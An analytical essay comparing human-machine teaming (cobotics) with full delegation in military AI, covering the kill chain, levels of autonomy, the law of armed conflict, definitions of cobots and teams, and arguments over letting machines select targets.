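# Human-machine teaming (cobotics) as an alternative to full delegation in tactical and operational military AI

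## Background: autonomy, the levels of war and the law on attacks

Human-machine teaming is the division of a military task between people and partly autonomous machines that depend on each other to reach a common goal. French-language authors mostly call the field cobotics, after the cobot, a robot built to work with a person who supplies the intention and keeps authority over the task. The main alternative is full delegation, in which a person activates a machine that then carries out the whole task and makes all the remaining decisions, including the critical ones. Armed forces use both. Air defence systems have had automatic firing modes since the 1980s, and headquarters staffs now plan strikes with software that proposes targets and weapons for an officer to approve.

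An attack, however, consists of a series of smaller tasks, and a force can give some of them to software and keep the others. Which of them it should delegate depends partly on who is fighting and how much time they have. A crew in contact with the enemy has far less time than a headquarters planning next week's operations.

### The tactical and operational levels

At the tactical level, forces plan and fight battles and engagements. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0, Operations* (2022), an engagement usually involves units of brigade size or smaller and lasts minutes or hours, while a battle, a set of related engagements, can involve divisions and corps for days or months. At the operational level, according to NATO's main doctrine for joint operations, *AJP-3*, commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns and major operations, linking tactical activity to strategic objectives. In the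 Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944, fitting land, sea and air forces into a single plan for the landings was operational work, while an infantry company's assault on one gun position behind the beaches was tactical.

Not everyone accepts that the operational level exists. Edwards, in *Does the Operational Level Exist?*, points out that the US Army wrote it into doctrine only in 1982, and that the Allies of the Second World War coordinated enormous operations without such a formal doctrine. Edwards concludes that the level answers a practical need but owes its standing largely to institutional belief. This dispute has little effect on the comparison of teaming and delegation, because tactical and operational work differ whatever they are called. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* allows 72 to 96 hours to prepare an air tasking order, the document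 that assigns a day's missions to aircraft. Each order normally covers 24 hours, and about five are at different stages of the process at any moment. A staff officer therefore has hours to question a piece of software but faces a great volume of its output, while a vehicle crew may have only a few seconds to consider one target.

### The steps of an attack

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from detecting a target to checking the damage. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A force must find something, fix its position, identify it, decide whether and how to attack it, strike, and assess the result. Identification has no step of its own in the American list but happens mainly during the fix, as Italy states in a national comment on NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000),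 published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces the American version to a 1996 speech in which the US Air Force chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to locate and target anything moving on the Earth's surface.

The steps stay the same whether or not there is time to plan. The Air Force calls targeting deliberate when staffs know of a target early enough to schedule an attack on it, and dynamic when the target turns up during the day's operations. Dynamic targeting may require staffs to complete the whole sequence in minutes.

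In the **find** stage, sensors pick up something that may be worth attacking. The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began with this stage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it started in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. The project led to a platform called the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform's computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone feeds, and people can check the labels. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024.

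**Fix and identify.** Staff turn more sensors on the detected object to establish exactly where and what it is. The Air Force breaks identification into three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends. Software helps by merging reports from many sensors, but a detection could easily come to be treated as a target in the process. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack using technology that is in service. Algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, and all twelve become potential targets, including one where unmarked trucks have been visiting a disused community building.

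Once a target has been identified, sensors must track it, and if they lose it, staff must fix it again or even find it again. Automated tracking dates back to at least the late 1950s, when SAGE, the American continental air defence network, generated tracks from scattered radars and showed operators which defences were in range.

The **decide** stage, which American doctrine calls the "target" step, involves most of the judgement. Staff check the proposed attack against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, match weapons to the desired effect and obtain approval. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step. According to Defense One (2026), a "weaponeer" at Central Command pairs targets with available munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail, planners turn the target database into a war plan,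 and operations staff write the orders.

Militaries now use software for this step too. In a Pentagon demonstration described by Newsmax, Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, compared the available assets and presented a commander with options. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons in the air campaign that began on February 28, 2026. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose forces also use AI in targeting tasks.

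**Strike and assess.** Someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and a weapon carries it out, often steering itself on the final approach. Staff then use sensors to assess the damage and recommend a second attack if the first one failed. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI tools were helping to assess battle damage in Iran as well as to pick targets.

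These steps need not involve many people. When an armed drone detects a target it can also attack, the Air Force expects finding and fixing to happen almost at once, and the crew may decide and strike without a lengthy approval process. At the tactical level, one or two people may therefore do work that a headquarters divides among several departments.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Autonomy is best described function by function rather than for a whole machine, since software can do one step and leave the next to a person. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report general agreement in the literature that autonomy is a spectrum. A system may have a lot of autonomy in movement and very little in sensing, identifying or engaging targets. For example, a drone may take off, avoid obstacles and fly home unaided but have no autonomy in its use of force,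 because it cannot release a weapon until its operator commands it.

Choosing the target is the most important function in the debate over weapons. The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon system, from a Pentagon directive, is one that can select and engage targets once activated, without further intervention by an operator. If a person has already selected the target, or a specific group of targets, the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its behavior is after launch.

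Some older weapons make the difference clearer. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) begins its history with the American "Fido" torpedo, which entered combat in May 1943 and used underwater microphones to home in on German submarines. An aircrew chose the submarine, so Fido counts as semi-autonomous. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 sat anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. People chose the place and the class of target, but the mine selected the individual submarine, so it counts as autonomous. The CBU-105 falls between the two. It is a bomb that scatters 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition picks its own vehicle. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. That is defensible, though the munition and the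 mine do much the same thing at the moment of attack and differ in how much a person decided beforehand.

A person can decide less in advance when a weapon searches a larger area and for longer. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to search some 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of an unintended attack too high, especially as the search grew in area or duration. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would also have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack. Sharing a task between a person and a distant machine involves the same trade-off.

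### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement is commonly described in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system performs a task, then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human *on* the loop, the system can sense, decide and act by itself while a person supervises and can abort the attack. The Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis work this way in their automatic modes, designed for raids too large for human operators to handle. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation, as with CAPTOR.

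The shorthand describes what people actually do poorly, partly because it doesn't specify which step of an attack the human takes part in. The aircrew that dropped a Fido torpedo was in the loop when it chose a submarine and out of it as soon as the torpedo hit the water. An officer who approves a strike that Maven has proposed is in the loop for the decision, but may have had no part in finding or identifying the target. Even official policy is difficult to express in these terms. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, whereas CNAS, writing about the 2012 version of the directive on autonomy, says it requires neither a human in the loop nor a human on it.

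The labels also don't indicate what the person knows. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of software that merges sensor data into a common picture for commanders. It recommends nothing but still influences their decisions. They concede that the same is true of any map or report, but a commander can at least send a scout to check a map. Someone who sees the battlefield only through the display cannot consider a fact that the display omits.

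Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that, after three weeks, the American campaign in Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one target every three to five minutes. This interval doesn't measure how much time each target received, since many people worked in parallel and staffs may have prepared some targets long before. Still, at this pace, "a human approved it" means little unless one also knows how many approvals each person gave. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 doubted that human checking could keep pace.

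Much of this worry stems from the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the campaign. It killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and Klare notes a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate it. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Press accounts collected by Forecast International mention old, archived intelligence about the school's position, and stale data can cause errors in a slow human process as well as a fast automated one. The case does support the narrower point that approval is worth little if the person giving it cannot tell that the information is out of date.

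A human in the loop does not guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the error to the cognitive overload of commanders who were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at the same time. It adds that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of those errors. Knowing that a human is in the loop is less useful than knowing what that person can see, how long they have to decide, and whether their refusal would stop the weapon.

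### The rules that every attack must meet

Any division of labour between humans and machines must at least comply with the law of armed conflict. Its rules on attacks appear most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the basic principles below as binding.

- *Distinction* requires the decision-maker to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objectives, and never at other civilians or at civilian objects.
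- *Proportionality* requires the decision-maker to refuse an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions in attack* require the decision-maker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, to warn them where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

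These duties fall at different points in the kill chain, so handing a step to a machine also means deciding how someone will meet the duty attached to it. Distinction depends above all on identification, and software can plausibly help with that, at least when the target has a recognisable signature, as a submarine or a missile launcher does. Telling whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals is much harder. Proportionality applies at the decision to attack. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in a building, but the law gives no formula for weighing their lives against military advantage, so somebody has to make the comparison. The duty to take precautions lasts until impact, or at least for as long as anyone can still divert the weapon or cancel the attack.

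A weapon can be lawful even if it cannot be recalled after launch, as with an artillery shell. But whoever launches it has to make the necessary judgements in advance, for everything the weapon might encounter. This was manageable for CAPTOR because the mine did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects in the deep water around it, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. On a road full of refugees and retreating soldiers, a judgement made an hour earlier may no longer be valid. Keeping a person involved for longer would help, provided the communications link holds and the person has time to understand the machine's reports.

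Military necessity, however, often favours giving tasks to machines. Missiles may arrive faster than a crew can sort the threats, a target may lie where no operator can observe it directly, and a commander may have good reason not to send soldiers into a building that the enemy has mined. In each case, the force must decide whether to delegate the whole task to a machine or have people and machines share it.

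## What a cobot is, and when a machine counts as a teammate

The word "cobot" comes from car manufacturing, where companies faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Robots already did some jobs in their plants, but they worked behind fences because a machine strong enough to lift a car door can also injure someone standing next to it. In 1995 General Motors and Northwestern University started a project on devices that would help assembly workers handle heavy parts. Edward Colgate, one of the inventors, explains in IndustryWeek's *Here Come the Cobots* that the aim was to use the strengths of both the automation and the operator instead of fully automating the job. Colgate, Witaya Wannasuphoprasit and Michael Peshkin introduced the word in a 1996 conference paper, defining a cobot as "a robotic device which manipulates objects in collaboration with a human operator" (quoted in Guertler, Tomidei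 et al., 2023, *When Is a Robot a Cobot?*).

Engineers and armed forces now apply "cobot" and "human-machine team" to machines that have little in common with the original cobot. Some share work with a person throughout a task. Others do the whole task after a single order, which is hard to distinguish from full delegation.

### A robot that could not move by itself

The first cobots had no motor to drive them. *"Cobots" Work with People* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996) calls the simplest one the unicycle. It was a single free-rolling wheel on a flat surface, with a handle, a sensor that measured the force on the handle, and a motor that could only steer. A person pushed the device while a computer set the wheel's direction, so even bad steering could not move it unless someone was pushing.

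Steering alone was enough to create a "virtual surface", a boundary that exists only in software but feels solid to the hand. Away from the boundary, the computer turned the wheel to follow the push, so the handle seemed to move freely in any direction. When the handle reached the boundary, the computer kept the wheel parallel to it. A wheel rolls easily forwards but resists slipping sideways, so a push into the boundary became a movement along it. Free movement resumed once the sensor registered a push away from the boundary. Peshkin and Colgate (1999), in *Cobots*, compare this to a straightedge, which helps most people draw a straight line faster and better than they can freehand.

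If the wheel rolls at speed *u* along a curve whose radius at that point is *r*, the computer must turn it at an angular speed of *u*/*r* to keep it on the curve. In free movement, the device should feel like an ordinary object of mass *m*, so a sideways push *F* should produce a sideways acceleration of *F*/*m*. A wheel rolling at speed *u* and turning at angular speed *ω* accelerates sideways by *uω*, so the computer sets *ω* = *F*/(*mu*). The faster the device moves, the harder the worker has to push to turn it, as with any heavy object.

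A motorised robot could produce a virtual surface, but its motors would have to push back as hard as the worker and the load pushed. Motors that strong are dangerous, and Peshkin and Colgate add that motor-driven surfaces had performed poorly in practice. The cobot's wheel only redirects the push, and the surfaces it produced could withstand well over 100 pounds of force.

General Motors built a three-wheeled version to take the doors off newly painted cars. It could control the angle of a load as well as its position. A door must follow one particular path to come off without scratching the paint. Close to the car, a virtual surface guided the worker to the right place to grip the door, and the cobot then confined the door to that path. The worker steered freely on the way to the storage rack. In some phases the worker controlled the position while the machine controlled the angle. The division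 of labour changed several times within one job, and Peshkin and Colgate thought nobody should fully automate it, because other parts of the job still needed human dexterity. A weapon mount that a gunner swings by hand, but that stops at the edge of an arc containing friendly troops, would work on the same principle.

### "La robotique soumise"

The word's original meaning did not last. Later cobots supplied limited motive force, and the word became a generic term for collaborative robots, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Twenty Years Later Cobots Co-opt Assembly Lines* (2016). In industry it came to mean mainly a robot arm that can work near people without a fence. The relevant standard requires at least one of four safety modes, such as stopping when someone comes close or limiting the arm's force. None of these modes requires the robot and the person to work together. Guertler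 and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Australia who made, sold, used or were considering buying cobots, and most said they did not use them collaboratively. One supplier remarked that selling a collaborative robot does not make the application collaborative. An army could easily buy a machine marketed for "teaming" and also end up not using it collaboratively.

French researchers widened the term in a different direction. *La cobotique* (Claverie, Le Blanc and Fouillat, 2013), subtitled "la robotique soumise" (robotics in submission), defines a cobot as a robot without autonomy that depends wholly or partly on a user, extends that person's actions and draws on their skill. The user no longer has to touch the machine or stand near it, so a surgical robot that a doctor steers from a console qualifies. So do exoskeletons, which are wearable powered frames such as the American HULC or the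 French Hercule, although the article notes that some authors keep these separate because the user is inside the device. It lists the military among the main fields of application, but most of its examples come from factories and hospitals.

The article's case for the cobot's submission to the person rests more on acceptance than performance. People fear autonomous robots partly because the robots can replace them, whereas a cobot needs the worker's expertise, and few patients would let an autonomous robot operate on them. The definition is less strict than the subtitle suggests, since the article allows for "pseudo-autonomous" systems under an operator's direction, but submission to the person's intention remains central to the French term.

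### Five ways of sharing a task

Salotti, Ferreri and colleagues (2017), in *Classification des Systèmes Cobotiques*, dropped the requirement that a cobot work in industry or in the same space as its user. Their definition covers any robot that collaborates with a person, including drones, which engineers rarely call cobots, and even cars. They examined how information and action pass between the person, the machine, the surroundings and any interface, such as a screen or joystick, and derived five types from ten cases.

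- In a *symbiotic system*, information travels from the surroundings to the machine, through the interface to the person, and back again as commands. Their example is a small observation drone flown with a joystick and immersive goggles. The person cannot fly and the drone does not interpret its own images, so each makes up for what the other lacks.
- An *augmented human* wears the machine. A soldier carrying a heavy load in an exoskeleton needs little or no interface, and the two act on the load at the same moment. The frame responds to its wearer's movements and takes in almost nothing about the surroundings.
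- In *subcontracting*, the person gives an order and the machine carries it out, interpreting the surroundings for itself. Salotti and colleagues give the cases of a guided factory vehicle and an aircraft on autopilot. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) offers a military one: an order to go to a certain map square and report enemy units, but otherwise stay silent except for a status update every three days.
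- In *effort assistance*, both act on the same object. A robotic arm bears the weight of a heavy part while a worker positions it. An arm that held up an artillery shell while a soldier guided it into the breech would do the same.
- In *intelligent assistance*, the machine mostly exchanges information with the person, like a reception robot that answers visitors' questions. A military version might accompany a patrol and answer spoken questions about what its sensors had picked up. Salotti and colleagues doubt that this is real collaboration and prefer to call such a machine a robot.

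One machine can belong to more than one type. The last of the ten cases is an arm that cleans industrial tanks. It scrapes automatically while an operator watches. If the result is poor, the operator stops it and takes over with a joystick, and the system changes from subcontracting to symbiotic. Many military drones work the same way, flying a set route until the operator takes over for a closer look.

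The classification has limits, some of which Salotti and colleagues admit. It leaves out safety, performance and the context of the task. A drone that films a road and one that drops a grenade on it produce the same diagram, although the consequences of a mistake are very different. The classification also excludes software without a body, because their definition of a robot requires sensors, a physical body, a programmable controller and a means of moving itself or other things. By this definition, a targeting platform such as Maven is not a cobot, however closely staff work with it.

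According to the article, a supervisor has to give instructions while the machine is running. Giving them all beforehand is programming, and the machine is then just a robot. By this test the CAPTOR mine was never a cobot, since nobody gave it instructions after laying it. The surveillance machine that reports every three days is a borderline case. Its operators are supervising it only if they can send it new orders; otherwise they have delegated the whole task. Subcontracting is thus the type closest to full delegation, and losing the radio link mid-mission can turn it into full delegation.

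### What makes a team

The word "team" has a separate history in research on people. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, start from a 1992 definition by Salas and colleagues, in which a team is two or more people, each with a specific role, who interact and adapt to one another in pursuit of a common and valued goal. Extending this definition to machines has caused a lot of confusion. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, mapped the citations among recent papers on the subject, then read the most connected ones. Most used "interaction", "cooperation", "collaboration" and "teaming" interchangeably. Berretta and colleagues found only one elaborate definition, by O'Neill and colleagues, which they thought focused too much on the technology and too little on the team.

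Berretta and colleagues therefore wrote their own definition, which Rickli and colleagues adopt for military use. It requires one or more people and one or more AI systems that are at least partly autonomous. Their abilities must complement each other, and their relationship must have the following features.

- *Interdependence*: neither can reach the common goal without the other's work.
- *Shifting roles*: the division of work changes as the task develops. In a vehicle crew, someone who has been watching for threats may start navigating when the route is blocked, and the machine would have to pick up and give up work in the same way.
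- *Two-way communication*: the machine reports, asks and conveys what it is about to do, as well as receiving orders.
- *Shared awareness*: both work from compatible pictures of the situation and of what the other will do next. Psychologists call the second of these a shared mental model.
- *Trust*: members rely on one another for things they cannot fully check.

Two of these conditions, shared awareness and trust, are harder to apply than they look. A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed preferred the term "distributed" awareness to "shared" awareness. That seems right, because a pilot and a drone don't need all the same information, only what each requires for its own part of the job. Trust is poor evidence that a team is working well, because a crew can trust a bad machine. It is also not obvious what it would mean for a drone to trust its pilot.

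The UK Ministry of Defence defines teaming much more broadly. Its concept note, written to guide the development of British forces up to 2035, describes human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems". Rickli and colleagues object that this covers almost anything. If a soldier flies a drone whose software identifies vehicles and artillery, and uses it to destroy one, the definition is met because a human, AI and a robot are effectively integrated, but the soldier has simply used a tool. They conclude that the term is meaningless if every use of a machine counts as teaming.

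The criticism fits the wording but is a little unfair to the document as a whole. Later on, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for controls that let operators raise or lower a machine's level of automation as the risks change, and for control of a machine to pass to whoever understands the situation best. Roles do shift in a sense under these arrangements, though only people shift them.

Rickli and colleagues propose a continuum from tool to collaborator to teammate. The relationship becomes more complex along the continuum, from one-way commands to fluid joint work, and the technology becomes more mature. A remotely piloted surveillance drone is a tool. They place Maven's image recognition between tool and collaborator because it has no part in deciding who does what. A "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, is closer to a teammate but does not qualify as one.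 As of early 2024, they found no real human-machine teams in operation.

A continuum suits the subject better than a yes-or-no definition, but in this one the human-machine relationship and the technology advance together, which they don't have to do. The General Motors door cobot had almost no intelligence, yet its division of labour was very fluid. An advanced autonomous weapon may have no relationship with anyone after launch.

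### Four test cases

**An exoskeleton** is a cobot by either French definition and the clearest example of submission, since it depends entirely on its wearer's movements. Soldier and frame may be physically interdependent, but the frame is not a teammate because its role cannot change and it has nothing to communicate beyond the forces on its joints. If it also had software that chose its settings, it would count as part of a team under the UK wording.

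**A drone operator with image recognition** is harder to classify. The drone on its own is a symbiotic system, in which the person does all the interpreting. Recognition software moves part of that work to the machine, and the operator may start looking mainly where the software has drawn a box. Rickli and colleagues argue that most of the criteria for a team are still missing, because the operator assigns every task and the software has no information about the operator's intent. But their label of "tool" understates the change, because the legal duty of distinction depends on identification, which the operator and the software now share without an agreed division of responsibility.

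An escort drone does not fit the French definition neatly, because it flies itself and so does not lack autonomy, yet it depends partly on a pilot for its orders. In Salotti and colleagues' terms, it is a subcontractor that reports back. It meets some of the team criteria, notably interdependence, because the pilot gains extra sensors or weapons and the drone needs someone to give it a purpose. Its obvious shortcoming is that it does not shift roles. A full teammate would recognise that the pilot was overloaded, take over part of the search unasked, and hand it back later.

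A sentry gun is a fixed weapon with sensors that monitor the approaches to a position. Suppose one has two settings. On the first, it detects movement, shows the picture to a guard and fires only if the guard permits it. The guard and the gun share the task, and the gun is a cobot in the French sense as long as the guard can understand the picture and refuse. On the second, the guard switches it on and it fires at whatever matches its target profile. It is then an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware is the same and the guard may be sitting a few metres away.

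The UK definition covers both settings. In each, a garrison, some software and a robot belong to one system, and the automatic setting may well be the more effective. Because the definition includes both teaming and full delegation, it is no help in choosing between them. The criteria of Berretta and colleagues do separate the two, but they also exclude nearly everything that armed forces have fielded. A more practical test, stricter than the UK definition but looser than those criteria, is whether a person, after activation, still contributes something that the task needs and that can change what the machine does. The guard does so only on the first setting.

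### Submission and autonomy

The French and the psychological definitions treat autonomy in opposite ways. Claverie and colleagues write that a robot progresses by gaining autonomy, whereas a cobot's progress is tied to the behaviour of the person it serves. Berretta and colleagues require some autonomy before they call a human and a machine a team. Taken literally, the two definitions imply that an escort drone that gained enough autonomy to become a teammate would stop being a cobot in the process.

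Separating autonomy from authority removes part of this conflict. An infantry corporal who decides how to cross a field, but not whether the platoon attacks the village, has a good deal of autonomy and is still subordinate. Rickli and colleagues quote a similar idea from Brill and colleagues, for whom teammates have "bounded autonomy", the freedom to use their own judgement within limits set by an organisation or a situation. Similarly, a drone can choose its own route while its pilot decides whether to use force. Its autonomy is compatible with submission if submission concerns the purpose of the task.

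It does not remove the conflict altogether. Berretta and colleagues, quoted by Rickli and colleagues, expect an AI teammate to be able to take over from the human, or set borders for the human, when the situation requires it. Many commanders would welcome such a border if it meant a drone blocked its pilot from attacking a building on the no-strike list. The first cobots did something similar when they stopped a worker from pushing a door into the paintwork, but an engineer had set that border in advance and the worker could feel where it was. If the machine sets the border itself during the fight, the person no longer has full authority over the task, and the machine is no longer a cobot by the French definition. An armed force may reasonably decide never to use a machine at the far end of the continuum, at least for tasks that involve weapons.

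### The dispute over the word

Some scholars object to calling a machine a teammate. In the preface to the 2024 study, Ladetto, who commissioned it for the Swiss defence procurement agency's technology branch, notes that a team normally implies solidarity and a willingness to surpass oneself for the others, and asks whether "use" or "interaction" would better describe a relationship with an instrument. Rickli and colleagues also cite experts who consider teaming a human prerogative and want to drop the anthropomorphic language. One work they cite on this point, an article about superior responsibility in international criminal law, is titled *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. Judging by the title, the worry is partly about blame. People can hold a teammate or subordinate to account, so calling a weapon by either name may make it seem to carry some of the responsibility that belongs to its user.

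The human-factors specialist interviewed for the study saw little point in using human teams as the standard for machines, because machines are inherently different from people. Researchers can use "team" as a working term for people and machines that coordinate on a task, much as engineers use "memory" for computers. Some published definitions use the word this way. One by Cuevas and colleagues, which Berretta and colleagues quote, covers any people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Rickli and colleagues were not persuaded by the specialist's view. They hold that anyone who builds such a team must also deal with its social side, including how soldiers come to trust a machine and talk to it under stress.

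The working definition is good enough for designing equipment, but it does not show that calling a machine a "teammate" is harmless. Berretta and colleagues cite research in which people accept an AI system more readily if they see it as a teammate, and they count this as an advantage. It may be one in an office, but a soldier deciding whether to believe a machine's identification of a target needs to accept it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Calling the machine a teammate could easily help the soldier accept correct identifications but make it harder to doubt wrong ones. The term "human-machine team" is probably too well established in military language to abandon, and using it for the whole arrangement does less harm than calling a weapon a "teammate".

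### Whether language-model agents change the answer

Rickli and colleagues based their negative finding of 2024 partly on what AI could not yet do. They quoted Seeber and colleagues (2020), who required a machine teammate to take on at least some of the steps of solving a complex problem: defining it, finding causes, proposing and comparing solutions, planning, acting, learning from past interactions and joining the review afterwards. Seeber and colleagues also judged that AI could not yet match human critical thinking and problem solving.

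That judgement is out of date. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, programs that pursue a goal by planning and using other software, do most of the things on the list in programming, mathematics and office work. They can ask what a vague instruction means, explain a plan in ordinary language, change it after an objection, and take over or return parts of a job partway through. Some of these arrangements between people and agents already meet a working definition of a team. The UK Ministry of Defence restricted its note to narrow AI and warned that its assumptions would lapse if machines approached the general abilities of a human brain. General-purpose agents have at least made the restriction to narrow AI look dated.

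The improvement is greatest, though, where the work consists of text, maps and databases, as in a headquarters, and where staff have time to discuss a plan. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* lists spatial coordination, physical safety and real-time adaptation to unstructured surroundings among the extra difficulties of teaming with robots. An agent that helps staff plan could therefore come closer to being a teammate than an escort drone does, even though it has no body and so is not a cobot.

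War also strains the relationship between soldier and machine. Rickli and colleagues point out that good communication, shared awareness and well-judged trust depend on conditions that soldiers rarely have in combat. Jamming can cut the link that carries an agent's explanations, and a person under fire may have no attention to spare when the machine reaches its limits and hands the task back. Better language models help with some of this, for example by making sense of a hurried or garbled order, but they cannot restore a lost link or give a tired operator more time.

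Making agents more capable does not settle the conceptual dispute either. If a team requires only coordination, adaptation and useful communication, trials and exercises can show whether a given unit counts as one. But Ladetto's preface suggests that members must also value the goal and feel some loyalty to one another. If so, no test of problem solving can show whether the unit is a team.

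## The arguments for full delegation and for teaming

Supporters of full delegation and supporters of teaming disagree mostly about one step of an attack, the choice of target. Few on either side object to a machine that navigates, keeps a camera on a moving vehicle or steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target. News reports often blur the difference between these tasks and choosing a target, because "autonomous drone" can mean either a drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot picked or one that picks the vehicle itself.

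### Delegating guidance and delegating the choice of target

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which retells a New York Times feature, describes an attack in which a pilot chose the target and delegated guidance to the drone. A surveillance drone found a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Another pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. A pilot known as Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Lipa selected the target, pressed a button and lost contact during the approach, but the drone kept correcting its course and hit.

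According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and found that letting small attack drones guide themselves raises their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a pilot needs fewer than two drones on average for one hit, down from between five and ten. The guidance module costs $50 to $100 per drone. But the hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose, not how well software chooses targets.

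At least some Ukrainian officers set the same limit. In 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment says his regiment's drones can lock onto targets and fly the last metres by themselves, but it uses none that select and attack targets without an operator.

### The case for full delegation

The argument for handing over the choice of target as well has three premises.

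1. Some fights leave no time for a person to decide, or no link to carry the decision.
2. In those fights, the machine chooses at least as well as a person would.
3. The commander who activates the machine has already made the human decision that the attack requires.

Politicians often support the premise about time by citing what adversaries will do. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, quotes Al Carns, then the British armed forces minister, telling the Financial Times that forces must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, since adversaries will not accept the same limits. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't show that any particular fight leaves no time for a human decision.

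A sceptic can answer that forces create much of the shortage themselves. A pilot can pick the target before the jamming starts, a second drone can relay the signal, and a fibre-optic cable can carry it where radio fails. An attacker can also often wait, unlike a ship's crew facing incoming missiles. Supporters of delegation reply that cables snap, relays get shot down, and waiting lets the enemy fire first. Their reply is convincing for defence and for targets that soon disappear, but much less so for a fixed target such as a fuel depot. A force could test the premise by giving crews relays, cables and preselected targets under realistic jamming. If they succeeded as often as the machine alone, the premise would be false for that kind of fight.

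Delegation can also worsen the shortage of time that motivates it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that once one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences, and the two could then escalate faster than anyone can intervene.

Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that no machine can replace human judgement in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from the whole scene, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

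The best reply comes from Ramos's own story. In August 2009, some twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the snipers and machine-gunners to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, and concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. The incident shows that human judgement, the standard against which a machine would be compared, can be poor even in an elite unit with good communications, though it doesn't show that a machine would have chosen correctly.

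Comparing average error rates would not be enough, though, because a soldier's misjudgement usually affects one engagement, whereas a flaw in a recognition model is present in every drone that carries the model, and an enemy who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly. Defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia already prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Deception works on people as well, and CSIS reports that developers designed some Ukrainian models to spot decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye.

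Trials with civilians, decoys and an opponent free to adapt could disprove the claim that a machine chooses targets as well as a person. The claim would fail if the machine alone attacked more wrong targets than a crew with the same sensors. Combat is unlikely to supply these figures. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Delegation has the most to offer in fights where data links are poor, so the evidence of how well it worked is weakest there.

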